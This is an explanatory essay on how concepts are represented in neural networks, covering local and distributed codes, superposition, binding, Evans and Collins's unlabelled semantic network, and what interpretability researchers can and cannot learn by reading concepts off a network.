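# Concept Nodes, Distributed Codes and Reading Concepts Off Neural Networks

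## Nodes, codes and binding: the basic ideas

Knowledge representation is the study of how a machine or a brain can hold facts about the world. One long tradition in the field gives each idea its own node in a network, with one node for *bird*, another for *canary*, and perhaps another for a particular canary. Artificial neural networks, which underlie today's language models, store what they have learned as numbers, and in most of them nobody assigns ideas to particular parts. Interpretability researchers try to work out which ideas a trained network represents and where. The older tradition is relevant to their work because, if each idea had its own node, a person could hope to see what the network has learned by looking at its nodes.

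### Units, weights and activations

A neural network consists of many small computing elements called units. Each unit holds one number at a time, called its activation. Units pass their activations along connections, each of which multiplies the activation by a number called its weight. A unit adds up the weighted activations that reach it and applies a fixed rule to the sum to get its own activation. Under the simplest rule, the activation is 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. A common modern rule, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0.

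Suppose a unit with threshold 1 receives a connection of weight 2 from a unit for feathers and one of weight −3 from a unit for barking. If only the feathers unit is active, the weighted sum is 2 and the receiving unit switches on. If the barking unit is active too, the sum falls to −1 and the receiving unit stays off.

In practice, a learning procedure sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes finding the right weights as the central goal of research on such networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that people choose the learning procedure but not what the network learns. Researchers therefore have to look for the concepts in a trained network.

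### Networks with labels

A semantic network is a diagram of knowledge whose nodes stand for ideas and whose links stand for relations between them. In a small one, an *is a* link runs from *canary* to *bird*, a *has part* link runs from *bird* to *wings*, and a *colour* link runs from *canary* to *yellow*. To decide whether canaries have wings, a program starts at *canary*, finds no link to *wings*, follows the *is a* link to *bird* and finds the link to *wings* there. The network stores the fact about wings once, and every kind of bird inherits it.

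All the meaning here lies in the words written beside the nodes and links. Without those words, only four dots and three lines remain, which is roughly the condition of a neural network. *Neurally Implementable Semantic Networks* (Evans and Collins, 2013) starts from this observation. M. Ross Quillian's influential early semantic network of 1967 used five types of link, including one for category membership and one for modification. A connection between neurons has only a direction and a strength, so it is hard to say how one connection could exert a "membership" influence and another a "modification" influence. Evans and Collins propose a semantic network without labels or typed links.

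### Local and distributed codes

The most obvious way to represent things in a neural network is to give each one its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. A group of units that represents only one thing still counts as a local representation.

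The table codes four animals both ways. In the last column, the left digit represents a unit for feathers and the right digit a unit for flight.

| Animal | Local code, four units | Distributed code, two units |
|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 |
| Penguin | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 |
| Bat | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 |
| Cat | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 |

In the local code, one active unit identifies the animal, but the distributed code requires reading both units, because the feathers unit is active for both the canary and the penguin. The cat's pattern is also the same as the pattern for no animal, so a practical code would add another unit to distinguish them. Whether a code is local or distributed depends on what is being coded. The two units that form a distributed code for animals form a local code for feathers and flight.

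Sharing units among concepts greatly reduces the number needed. A local code needs one unit for each thing it represents, while a hundred on-off units can form about 10^30 patterns, which Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, notes is far more than the number of concepts anyone needs. Sharing also makes what the network learns about one thing apply to similar things. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If gorillas have a similar pattern, the same weight changes make the network predict that gorillas like onions too. With one unit per animal, only the chimpanzee unit's connections change, so applying the fact to gorillas requires another mechanism.

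A distributed code can be ambiguous when two things are present together. A penguin and a bat give 0 1 1 0 in the local code, which shows two animals. In the distributed code they turn on the feathers unit and the flight unit, which is also the pattern for a canary. Feldman calls this cross-talk and regards it as the fundamental problem of codes that share units.

A local code is easy to understand, Hinton and colleagues write, "because the structure of the physical network mirrors the structure of the knowledge". Each unit gives the theorist a "handle", something to name. But even with one unit per concept, activation usually spreads from a concept's unit to its neighbours, so many units are soon active at once and their combined influences produce the network's behaviour. A person can therefore know what every unit stands for and still be unable to say what the network will do. Whoever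 put in the connections by hand may feel that they understand the result, but Hinton and colleagues warn that this understanding "can often be illusory".

### Nodes and units

People who argue about concept nodes tend to confuse whether an idea has its own node with what that node consists of. Evans and Collins firmly hold that any two ideas a network recognises must have separate nodes, however closely related the ideas are, but they leave open several possibilities for what a node is made of.

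The simplest node is a single unit. A more robust node is a group of neurons that fire together and represent no other idea. Feldman suggests that three or five neurons per concept would protect a brain against the daily death of cells. Groups can also overlap, so that one neuron belongs to the nodes of several ideas. Wickelgren, a theorist of such neural groups whom Evans and Collins follow, preferred overlapping groups because the same number of neurons then yields many more nodes. A node may also be a recurring pattern of activity in space and time.

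A network can therefore have a node for every idea even if none of its units belongs to a single idea. Hinton and colleagues present distributed codes as a way of building semantic networks, not as a rival to them. In their example, all apes share one pattern over a first set of units and differ over a second set. The shared part serves as a node for the category, and the whole pattern serves as a node for the particular kind of ape. Anyone who inspected the units one at a time would find no "ape unit" and might wrongly conclude that the network does not represent the category.

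### Features and superposition

Interpretability researchers mostly talk about features instead of nodes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several meanings of "feature", including a single neuron and a direction in the space of activations. Here the word means a direction, as in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

If we plot the activations of two units on the two axes of a plane, each state of the pair is a point and a feature is an arrow from the origin. The more strongly the feature is present, the further it moves the state along its arrow. Two features can lie along the axes, so that each unit responds to only one of them. Rotating both arrows by 45 degrees makes each unit respond to both features, and researchers call such units polysemantic. The rotation loses no information, because the arrows are still at right angles and rotating them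 back restores the original code. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to distinguish polysemantic units from superposition.

Superposition means representing more features than there are units. If each feature is an arrow on a plane, three arrows cannot all be at right angles to each other, so at least some must overlap. Shi and colleagues use the example of three arrows of length 1 set 120 degrees apart, an arrangement that small trained networks adopt. To read a feature, one measures how far the state extends along that feature's arrow and sets any negative result to zero, as a ReLU does.

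- With only the first feature present, at strength 1, the three measurements are 1, −½ and −½. The ReLU removes the negatives and leaves 1, 0, 0, which is exactly right.
- With the first two present at strength 1, the measurements are ½, ½ and −1. The reading ½, ½, 0 picks out the right features at half their true strength.
- With all three present equally, the arrows cancel and the state returns to the origin. No method of reading can tell this from the absence of all three.

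The trick pays, then, when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at the same time.

Researchers often use three tools to look for such features. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from a network's activations whether a concept is present. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In an intervention, researchers change an activation and observe how the output changes. Interventions matter because probes and sparse autoencoders can find features that the network doesn't use. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron for "blue". To count as one, it should respond strongly to the word "blue" and hardly at all elsewhere, and raising or lowering its activation should push the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts.

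### The binding problem

So far each idea has stood alone, but scenes and sentences combine ideas. In the standard example, given by Evans and Collins, a network has one unit each for *red*, *blue*, *circle* and *square*. A red circle and a blue square activate all four units, and so do a blue circle and a red square. The activations show which properties are present but not which belong together. This is the binding problem, and it arises here even though every unit has a clear meaning.

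*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) describes the same ambiguity with a red apple and a green pear, using its older name, the "superposition catastrophe". In that phrase, superposition means the mixing of objects, whereas in the three-arrows example it means the packing of features. A network can have either problem without the other.

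The difficulty remains even when only one object is shown at a time. Hinton and colleagues consider a response that should occur for some pairings of properties but not others. Suppose a unit should switch on for a red circle or a blue square and stay off for a red square or a blue circle. Let *r*, *b*, *c* and *s* be the weights from the units for red, blue, circle and square, and let *t* be the threshold. The first two cases require *r* + *c* and *b* + *s* each to exceed *t*, so the four weights must sum to more than 2*t*. The other two require *r* + *s* and *b* + *c* each to be at most *t*, so the same sum must be at most 2*t*. No choice of weights satisfies both conditions.

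*Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations* (O'Reilly and Busby, 2001) divides solutions to the binding problem into two broad kinds. The first adds a temporary signal, such as timing, so that the *red* and *circle* units fire in step with each other and out of step with *blue* and *square*. The second adds units that respond to combinations, but giving every combination its own unit soon requires too many units. Feldman estimates that six visual properties with ten values each would need a million units for each point in the visual field.

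O'Reilly and Busby show that far fewer can suffice. With three colours and three shapes, there are eighteen possible scenes of two objects that differ in both colour and shape. Six property units can't distinguish them all, because each scene activates the same units as one other scene. One extra unit, active whenever a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle is present, separates every pair. This unit has no simple name, and an observer can identify the scene from its activity only by also reading the other six.

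### Lasting and temporary binding

Some combinations are worth storing in memory. For example, a person who has met a particular fox remembers its colour, its torn ear and the garden where it stood as one thing. Evans and Collins use what they call a binder unit for this, a node in memory connected to each of the parts. When enough of the parts are active, the binder becomes active too and can then reactivate the rest. The binding lasts as long as the connections do.

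Other combinations are temporary. "Ann has the key and Ben has the map" creates two pairings that the next sentence may reverse, so a permanent node for Ann-with-the-key would make little sense. The network has to mark who has what only while the sentence matters. Evans and Collins say that their scheme deals with stored combinations and that a working model would also need active binding, possibly through synchronised firing. Greff and colleagues treat temporary binding as the central problem, because training fixes a network's weights while the pairings change with every input. One remedy they review is to give each object a slot, a separate set of units with the same layout, so that *red* and *circle* are in one slot and *blue* and *square* in another.

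So a concept node might be anything from one unit to a pattern across thousands, and even a network with a clear node for each property can fail to represent which properties belong together. If every concept has its own node, can a person see what information the network holds and what it is about to do? And if the network spreads concepts over many units, or binds them into combinations, does it become unreadable again?

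## A network whose nodes get their meaning from their links

Evans and Collins propose a semantic network without labels or typed links. They give rules for building it from nodes and plain links, and argue that neurons could in principle do what the rules require. Their paper includes no trained model or experiment.

### Five criteria

Evans and Collins start from five requirements:

1. A node gets its meaning from its links to other nodes or to events in the environment, never from a label.
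2. Different ideas need separate nodes, even when the ideas are related. An idea here is any possible subject of thought.
3. A link may have a direction and a weight, but no other meaning of its own.
4. The network must nevertheless represent how things are related.
5. The network should not store the same information many times over.

Any words in a diagram of such a network are there only for the reader. The hard part is representing relations without link types, and most of the scheme is designed to do this.

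Besides membership and modification, Quillian's link types stood for "or", "and", and triples of subject, relation and object. CogSci Summaries, an online collection of notes on cognitive science papers, illustrates the "and" type with the phrase "old red house", where the link joins *old* and *red* so that both can modify *house*. A computer program can check a link's label and handle each type differently, but a neuron only sums its inputs. If 0.7 arrives along a "membership" link and another 0.7 along a "modification" link, each raises the sum by the same amount, and later neurons can't tell which input came from which type of link. One could try using strong weights for membership and weak ones for modification, but weights already determine how much one neuron influences another, and Evans and Collins consider it strained to make them encode the link type too.

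Plain links can still be enough to answer some questions. Suppose *blue* has links from both *sky* and *colour*, while other nodes have a link from only one of the two. The question "What colour is the sky?" activates *sky* and *colour*, and if a node needs two active neighbours to switch on, only *blue* does so. This style of retrieval, called spreading activation, looks easy to build from neurons, but it handles relations poorly. Because the links are all alike, they show that *mother*, *father* and *child* are related, but not that a mother is related to a father in one way and to a child in another.

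### What a node stands for

Each node in the scheme stands for a "bound integration" of its neighbours' meanings, joining them into one idea. The node for *fox* links to *pointy ears*, to *intelligence* and to a node for one particular fox that somebody once saw. That node has its own links to the remembered scene. Evans and Collins prefer "integration" to "combination" because they want the word to cover alternatives too. For example, a node for *season* joins spring, summer, autumn and winter, although no two of them occur together.

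Linked concepts help to define each other. Pointy ears help to define foxes, and foxes help to define pointy ears as something that foxes have. These definitions would be entirely circular if every node linked only to other nodes, so some nodes must link to events outside the network, such as light falling on one patch of the retina. Evans and Collins accept that without such links, every node would be meaningless.

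The older semantic networks already treated meaning as spread over many nodes. In *Word Concepts*, Quillian (1967) defined a word's full concept as all the nodes a program can reach by tracing outwards from the word's starting node, plus the relationships among them. His program had labelled links to follow, whereas Evans and Collins have only the pattern of connections. Whether that pattern suffices for the network itself is a separate question from whether an observer could use it to tell which node is *fox*.

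### Categories and their members

Every idea needs a node, so a network that represents flowers must have a type node for the category *flower* and an instance node for each individual flower, such as flower #217. The properties that flowers share attach to the type node, and each instance node acquires them through a single link to it.

A network that records *m* traits separately for each of *n* individuals needs *n* × *m* links. If the traits attach to a type node instead, it needs *n* + *m*. For two hundred flowers with ten shared traits, that is 210 links instead of 2,000. Correcting a mistaken trait then takes one change instead of two hundred, which Evans and Collins value at least as much as the saving in links. An individual flower can also have links of its own, for its location, its peculiarities and any exception to what is normal for flowers.

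Feldman arrived at the same arithmetic from a different problem. If *N* units together encode one concept, and the concept has to connect to *M* others, wiring them directly takes *N* × *M* links, while routing everything through one intermediate unit takes *N* + *M*. He used this against fully distributed codes, in which every unit helps encode every concept. He argued that any serious reduction in their wiring would bring back something like a concept node.

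### Relations as nodes

Links no longer need types if the types are moved into nodes. John Sowa's Conceptual Graphs, an earlier notation, place an intermediate node between two related ideas, so that a path runs from *cloud* through *is in* to *sky*. The middle node's label still specifies the relation. Evans and Collins replace that label with a link to a type node for the relation. They treat "the cloud is in the sky" as one instance of being in something, much as flower #217 is one instance of a flower. *Is in* then has to be defined only once, at its type node.

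This is enough for a symmetrical relation. "Segment #4190 is parallel to segment #4192" takes four nodes: two for the line segments, one for this case of parallelism and one for parallelism in general.

In most relations, the items have different roles. If one segment is above another, the network must record which is on top, and it can't use the order of the links to do this because a neuron that sums its inputs has no first or second input. Evans and Collins therefore add nodes for the positions in a relation, such as *above-top* and *above-bottom*, and link each segment to its position. They compare this to naming arguments in programming. Draw('circle', 100, 'sky blue') works only if the values are in the right order, whereas Draw(size = 100, shape = 'circle', color = 'sky blue') works in any order because it names each value's role.

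Even position nodes are not enough when one thing takes part in several relations. Evans and Collins consider four line segments in a row, each beside the next. The two middle segments are each on the right of one neighbour and on the left of the other, so both have links to *beside-left* and to *beside-right*. Those links do not record which position goes with which neighbour. An observer could still work this out by starting from the ends of the row, but three people sitting round a table have no ends to start from. Each has one neighbour on the left and one on the right, so if two of them swap seats, every link stays the same.

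This is the binding problem again, with positions and neighbours in place of colours and shapes, and another layer of nodes solves it. A position-instance node stands for, say, "segment 2 as the left-hand one of segments 2 and 3". It links to the segment, to *beside-left* and to that particular case of being beside. The row of four segments needs four such nodes, two for each middle segment. The end segments have only one role each, so they can link directly to their positions.

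The statement "Alaska is in the United States" illustrates the whole scheme. Alaska is inside the United States but also contains Anchorage, so the network must distinguish its role as a contained place from its role as a container.

| Node | Kind | Links to |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska | a thing | United States; Alaska's place in this fact |
| United States | a thing | Alaska; the United States' place in this fact |
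| "Alaska is in the United States" | relationship instance | *includes / is within*; both places |
| *includes / is within* | relationship type | this fact and others like it; *includer*; *included* |
| *includer* | position type | *includes / is within*; the United States' place |
| *included* | position type | *includes / is within*; Alaska's place |
| The United States' place in this fact | position instance | United States; *includer*; this fact |
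| Alaska's place in this fact | position instance | Alaska; *included*; this fact |

That makes eight nodes and, counting each connection once, ten links. The direct link between Alaska and the United States records only that the two are involved with each other, and the other nodes specify how. "Flower #217 is in garden #11" needs only six nodes if neither the flower nor the garden has any other role, because the two position instances are then unnecessary.

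An ordinary semantic network would use two nodes and one labelled link for the same fact. Some of the extra nodes are shared, since *includes / is within*, *includer* and *included* serve every fact about containment. A new fact about two things that already have nodes adds three nodes, one for the fact and two for the places in it. Evans and Collins concede that their scheme uses more nodes than most semantic networks. The benefit is that it treats a relation as an idea like any other, so a system that could form a new type node for a newly met kind of flower could also form one for a newly met kind of relation.

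### Weights, and two directions of meaning

So far every link has counted equally. With weights, the network can represent how important one idea is to another. Petals matter more to *flower* than bees do, because every flower in the example has petals. Other insects can pollinate a flower, and pollination is only one part of its life. The link from *petal* to *flower* should therefore have a larger weight than the link from *bee* to *flower*.

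Links in opposite directions can have different weights, and Evans and Collins distinguish the meaning a node gets from each direction. A node's conditional meaning is whatever tends to activate it, which depends on its incoming weights. Its consequential meaning is whatever it tends to activate, which depends on its outgoing weights. For example, the conditional meaning of *rain* is that drops of water are falling from clouds, and its consequential meaning includes puddles, wet clothes and poor traction.

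Their comparison of "red and yellow" with "red or yellow" shows the difference most clearly. The weights below are made up for illustration. A node switches on when its input exceeds 1.

| Node | Weight from each colour | Weight to each colour |
|---|---|---|
| *red and yellow* | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| *red or yellow* | 1.2 | 0.6 |

If only *red* is active, it sends 0.6 to *red and yellow*, which stays off, and 1.2 to *red or yellow*, which switches on. If activity starts at a combined node instead, *red and yellow* sends enough to switch on both colours, since both must be present. *Red or yellow* sends too little to switch on either colour without further input. The two combined nodes have the same neighbours, so only the weights distinguish them.

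So a node's meaning in such a network has two parts, and finding out what turns the node on reveals only one of them. The test Barez and colleagues describe for a "blue" neuron covers both.

Links from specific nodes to general nodes are also stronger than the links back. Activity in "Alaska is in the United States" should usually activate *includes / is within*, but activity in *includes / is within* should not activate every fact about containment in the network.

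All these weights are positive. Evans and Collins leave out negative weights partly because a real neuron generally either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. They suggest that a negative link could show that one idea is excluded from another's meaning, which would help represent "The chair is not green", but they do not develop this.

### The numbers from one to six

The largest example in the paper represents what a child might know on first learning numbers. It has nodes for the numbers one to six and for three generic numbers, *a*, *b* and *n*. It includes six cases of one number succeeding another, nine sums and eight equalities. The equalities include 3 + 2 = 5 and *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*, so the network does not store 2 + 3 = 5 separately. The whole network has 88 nodes and 366 directed links.

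That looks extravagant for so little arithmetic, and Evans and Collins check by calculating how much information the diagram contains. They count the bits needed to specify which nodes connect to which, and add 4 bits per link for a weight with sixteen possible levels. For *n* nodes and *l* links, the total is approximately

*l* × (4 + log₂(*e* × *n*² / *l*)),

where *e* is about 2.718. With 88 nodes and 366 links, this comes to nearly 10 bits per link, or about 3,600 bits altogether. A written version of the same facts runs to about 1,600 characters, which take 13,000 bits in ordinary text encoding and 4,200 after compression with the standard program gzip.

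The comparison answers the worry about extravagance reasonably well, because a network can have many more nodes than there are things to talk about and still take no more storage than a paragraph of English. The comparison is rough, since the text includes the words people use to name the ideas and the network does not, and a better compressor might shrink the text further. The calculation also measures only storage. Deducing 2 + 3 = 5 from 3 + 2 = 5 requires some process that applies the rule about *a* and *b*, and the paper does not specify one. The number network has no links to the outside world either, though Evans and Collins suggest that *2* might eventually link to a pair of shoes and *3* to the corners of a triangle.

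### How many nodes a brain could afford

Evans and Collins agree that it is impossible to have a node for every idea that anyone could have. They imagine a small square of 25 tiles, each in one of ten colours. There are 10^25 such patterns, about 10^14 times the number of neurons in a human brain. Clever coding wouldn't help, because singling out one pattern takes about 80 bits however the brain implements the node. Storing a node for each pattern would require some 80 billion bits at every synapse.

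Evans and Collins answer that a brain needs nodes only for the combinations it meets. The eyes take in a new view roughly every 300 milliseconds, which would add up to 10 billion views over 95 years without sleep. Allowing for several distinguishable things in each view, they put the upper limit at 50 billion things. The cortex has fewer neurons than that, so they add forgetting. In their example, a node's chance of surviving is one divided by the square root of its age in views, so a node that is a hundred views old (about 30 seconds) has a one in ten chance. With five things in every view, about a million nodes remain at the end of the lifetime, or one for every 10,000 neurons in the cortex.

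The conclusion doesn't depend much on that rate of forgetting. If survival fell only with the fourth root of age, the same formula would leave about 210 million nodes, roughly 2% of the number of cortical neurons. A more serious gap is that the estimate covers things seen but doesn't separately count the relationship and position nodes needed for facts about them. The cortex has room for these nodes, since Evans and Collins calculate that it could also hold a hundred times as many category nodes, but the paper doesn't estimate how many facts a person stores.

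In *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, Collins and Jin conclude that a brain built on single-purpose concept nodes must also have a second population of nodes that encodes the current input in a distributed way. Any brain must be able to register scenes it has never encountered before, and only a distributed code has enough patterns for that. "Grandmother cell" is the colloquial name for a neuron that responds to only one person, object or memory. A local code, which uses such cells, can be as efficient as any other for stored memories, because the information about them is in the synapses.

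### Making the network run

Evans and Collins say it "remains to be seen" whether neural networks can store meaning in this way. Their scheme does not specify how activity should spread from node to node, when the network should create or delete a node, or how a weight should change with experience. They propose to settle these questions first in software, at the level of whole nodes, and only then to look for an implementation in neurons.

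Evans and Collins leave open whether the groups of neurons that form nodes can overlap, and the answer would also affect everything above. If two nodes share neurons, a synapse that belongs to a link of one also belongs to a link of the other, so the network could no longer adjust each link separately. Evans and Collins note this danger and suggest that sparse codes, in which few neurons are active at once, might limit it.

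Some parts of the scheme resemble working models. Collins and Jin describe a memory model by Baum, Moody and Wilczek with 1,000 on-off input neurons, of which 50 are active for any one person, one for each of 50 properties. The model stores a person by setting the input weights of an unused memory neuron to match the active inputs. When the same pattern returns, the memory neuron has 50 matches, against an average of 2.5 for an unrelated pattern. A quarter of the stored pattern still gives about 12.5 matches. With a threshold between 2.5 and 12.5, the neuron responds to this fragment and then reactivates the remaining properties. The memory neuron is a binder unit with specified dynamics, although it stores only a bundle of properties and has nothing corresponding to *above-top*.

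Feldman takes an older design for simple relations from his student Lokendra Shastri. An intermediate unit joins a concept, a property and a value, for example *ham*, *has-taste* and *salty*, and switches on when any two of the three are active. Activating *ham* and *has-taste* therefore activates *salty*. The same network can also run the other way and identify a salty, pink food as ham. In Evans and Collins's terms, the intermediate unit is a relationship instance. It doesn't need position nodes because a food, a property and a taste could hardly swap roles. Feldman thought that links between compact concepts were the only viable way to represent relations in general, but added that nobody had made this work except in simple cases.

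Shastri (1987), in *A Connectionist Encoding of Semantic Networks*, turned the design into a complete system and simulated it. The network answers two kinds of question: what value a concept probably has for some property, and which concept best fits a description. It needs no central controller, and the time it takes is proportional to the number of levels in the hierarchy of categories. However, each concept node has six input sites, and the node multiplies the inputs at some sites and divides by those at another. A link's effect therefore depends on the site where it arrives, so the sites in effect give the links types. The system shows that concept nodes can retrieve facts by spreading activation, but not that they can do so under the third of Evans and Collins's criteria. Shastri names the precise multiplication as the system's one serious violation of biological plausibility.

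The closest implemented system is probably Dietrich Dörner's Psi architecture, along with its descendant, Joscha Bach's MicroPsi. Bach defines MicroPsi's simulated agents entirely as networks of spreading activation, which he calls node nets. Psi places a "gating" node between two related nodes and links it to a node for the relation's type, exactly as Evans and Collins do. According to Evans and Collins, Bach showed that an architecture of this sort can learn and produce effective behaviour on its own. However, Psi has a fixed set of four relations: "part of", "follows", and their inverses. Evans and Collins want a network to learn an open-ended set of relations from experience, and the results with Psi do not show that a network can do this.

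### An objection to storing facts at categories

Type nodes depend on the assumption that memory stores the shared properties of things with their category, which psychologists who favour distributed codes have long attacked. Evans and Collins support the assumption by citing experiments by Quillian and the psychologist Allan Collins (not the Collins of the 2013 paper). People were quicker to confirm that canaries can sing than that canaries have skin, as one would expect if *sing* attaches to *canary* and *skin* to a more distant category. The effect disappeared when later experiments controlled for other differences between such statements.

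Other findings also fit the hierarchy poorly. People confirm that a chicken is an animal faster than they confirm that it is a bird, although *bird* should lie on the path from *chicken* to *animal*. Patients with semantic dementia, which gradually destroys knowledge of meanings, forget that a tiger has stripes before they forget that it has fur. If memory stored stripes with the tiger and fur at a higher node, one might expect the opposite.

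These results are less of a problem for Evans and Collins's scheme than for a plain hierarchy, because the scheme's links have weights. Activation could travel from *chicken* to *animal* faster over a strong direct link than through *bird*. And since specific nodes send strong links to general ones, a damaged *tiger* node might still activate its category when it could no longer activate its stripes. These are only possible explanations, as nobody has simulated the scheme to see whether it behaves like the patients. Each shortcut like the one from *chicken* to *animal* also stores something the network could have inherited, and enough of them would cancel the storage savings that type nodes were meant to provide.

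The deeper objection is that it is unclear which category a fact should be attached to. Most plants have leaves, but pines have needles. If the network attaches leaves to *plant*, it must somehow cancel them for pines. If it attaches leaves only to the plants that have them, it can no longer infer that a new plant probably has leaves.

Evans and Collins allow an instance or a subtype to have links for its exceptions, so *pine* can link to *needles*. But with only positive weights, *pine* still activates *plant*, which activates *leaves*. Negative links, which they leave for later, would solve this. If *plant* sends 1.2 to *leaves* and *pine* sends −1, the total is 0.2, so *leaves* stays off if its threshold is 1.

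Shastri's simulations handle a harder case without negative links. Most molluscs have shells, but most cephalopods, a group of molluscs that includes squid and octopuses, do not. The nautilus is a cephalopod that always has one. Shastri sets the weights from counts of how many members of each category have each property, and scales the results so that the likelier answer scores 1. For molluscs, *shell* scores 1 and *skin* 0.43. For cephalopods, *shell* scores 0.25 and *skin* 1, and for the nautilus, *shell* scores 1 and *skin* 0. So a network with category nodes can handle exceptions, and exceptions to exceptions, if its weights reflect how often each property occurs.

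The simulation does not show where categories come from, because a person chose *mollusc* and *cephalopod*, decided which properties to record for them and supplied the counts. Evans and Collins expect a system to keep forming new types as it encounters new things, but they give no rule for when a group of things should get a type node.

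## What it means to read a concept off a network

Whoever set up Shastri's simulations chose the categories and so knew what every node stood for. Researchers who study a trained network start without that knowledge. When they say they have read a concept off the network, they may mean any of five things.

| Achievement | Question | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Locating | Where in the network is this concept? | A unit, group of units or direction that carries it |
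| Identifying | Which concept does this part stand for? | Evidence that favours one concept over its rivals |
| Decoding | Is the concept active now? | A rule that gives the right answer from the activations, on new inputs |
| Showing use | Does behaviour depend on it? | A change in the output when someone changes this part's activation |
| Listing | Is anything missing? | An inventory, with grounds for thinking it complete |

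Locating means looking for the part of a network that corresponds to a given concept, while identifying means looking for the concept that a given part stands for. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) starts from several dimensions of human experience, such as the senses, social life and one's own motion, and looks for features in a language model that correlate with them. The feature it picks for self-motion has a correlation of 0.43, but its automatically generated label is "Forceful or momentous events and qualities". The search located a feature related to motion without identifying what the feature stands for. Most of the features found this way have no obvious meaning.

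### Erasing the labels

Evans and Collins's network makes a good test case because every idea in it has a node by design. Suppose an observer has a diagram of such a network that shows all its internal links, weights and current activations, but has no words and leaves out the links to the outside world. The observer can see that a node is active, and can switch it off in a running copy to see what else changes. This may show that the network's behaviour depends on the node, but not that the node stands for foxes.

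The wiring offers some clues to what each node stands for. "Segment #4190 is parallel to segment #4192" uses four nodes: one for each segment, one for parallelism in general, and one for this case of parallelism, which links to the other three. Among these four nodes, those three can't be told apart by their wiring, because each has just one link, to the same neighbour. A second pair of parallel segments would give the node for parallelism in general a second link, which would distinguish it from the segment nodes, but the two segments in each pair would still be interchangeable.

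The same thing happens with "Alaska is in the United States", even though its two roles differ, whereas parallelism treats both segments alike. If we swap Alaska with the United States, *includer* with *included*, and the nodes for their places in the fact, all ten links among the eight nodes are preserved. The erased diagram therefore fits "The United States is in Alaska" equally well. The position nodes show that the two roles differ, but not which is which. Adding the fact that Alaska contains Anchorage doesn't help, because the whole chain could be reversed. The weights need not help either, because Evans and Collins make links from specific nodes to general ones stronger in both halves of the diagram equally.

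Larger networks are less symmetrical. An observer who finds one node in the same role fifty times might guess that it represents a country with fifty states, but that guess relies on the observer's prior knowledge of countries. Similarly, someone who knows arithmetic might recognise the numbers from one to six by their order and their sums. However, the same pattern would fit six rods, each longer than the last by the length of the shortest, if addition meant laying rods end to end. An observer can use structure to rule out many interpretations, but not to distinguish between things that have the same structure.

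The links to the outside world that ground the nodes' meanings also let an observer recover their labels. If each segment node connects, through other nodes, to the patches of retina where that segment's image falls, the observer can show a line in one place and see which node switches on. In a diagram of only part of a network, Evans and Collins allow labels to stand in for grounding outside that part, and these labels summarise evidence that someone else could check.

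Listing also misses things that a network can answer questions about but has no node for, such as 2 + 3 = 5 in the number network. Woods (1975), in *What's in a Link*, gives a similar example from a 1963 program by Lindsay that stored families as parents and their children. The program had no entry for uncles, but it answered questions about them by looking for brothers of the mother or father. Woods adds that one can often infer an effectively infinite number of relations from a store of facts, so no system could store them all.

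With these cases in hand, the argument that concept nodes make a network readable can be set out in steps:

1. Every idea the network recognises has its own node.
2. An observer can pick out each node.
3. An observer can tell which idea each node stands for.
4. An observer can tell whether each node is active.
5. Therefore, an observer can tell which ideas the network recognises and which of them are active.

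The first premise is true by design in Evans and Collins's scheme, but has to be checked for a trained network. The second is easy to satisfy if each node is a single unit, and harder if nodes are overlapping groups of neurons. The fourth follows from the second, at least if the observer can measure everything. The third needs labels or grounding, which the first premise doesn't supply. The conclusion also doesn't cover how the network uses its ideas, or what it can work out from the ideas that have nodes.

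### Names that inform only the reader

AI researchers argued about labels in the 1970s, when they wrote semantic networks by hand. Woods complained that these networks often left the meaning of a link to the reader. In one of his examples, the node JOHN has a link named HEIGHT to 6 FEET and a link named HIT to MARY. A reader sees that the first gives a measurement and the second reports an action, but the program has two links of the same form. Woods wrote that "it is not sufficient to leave it to the intuition of the reader", because the machine also has to treat the two links correctly.

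A node can be ambiguous in the same way. Woods describes a node with links to TELEPHONE and BLACK that could stand for either the idea of a black telephone or the claim that telephones are black. He proposed an extra link, called EGO, to record what the node's creator meant it to stand for. He intended the link to help the human researcher first and eventually the system itself. Until the system has procedures that use it, an EGO link is just a more careful label. John Sowa's survey *Semantic Networks* traces today's description logics, which are formal languages for defining concepts, back to Woods's approach.

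Drew McDermott made the corresponding complaint about node names in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). He criticized networks that represent happiness by linking a node called HAPPINESS to one called STATE-OF-MIND. His test was to replace a name with an arbitrary symbol, like G1073, and ask whether the programmer still admires the system. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* extends the test to every name at once. Once someone deletes the names, they "don't grow back", and nobody could tell whether G1071(G1072, G1073) is about happiness or hamburgers.

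McDermott applied the same test to programs. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND assumes what he ought to show. According to the passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he should call it G0034 and see whether he can convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, revived the complaint and listed this kind of naming as one of four fallacies that can make AI researchers overconfident.

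Evans and Collins's scheme passes the first part of this test, since erasing the names would change nothing in the network. Whether an observer could recover the names depends on grounding. An observer could relabel *fox* by showing the network foxes, but the number network has no links to the outside world, so the observer would have only the structure of its 88 nodes to work from.

Interpretability researchers now name network features on a large scale. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives a language model some texts that strongly activate a feature, and the words and word fragments that the feature makes more or less likely in the output, and asks for a short label. These two kinds of evidence closely match what Evans and Collins call conditional and consequential meaning.

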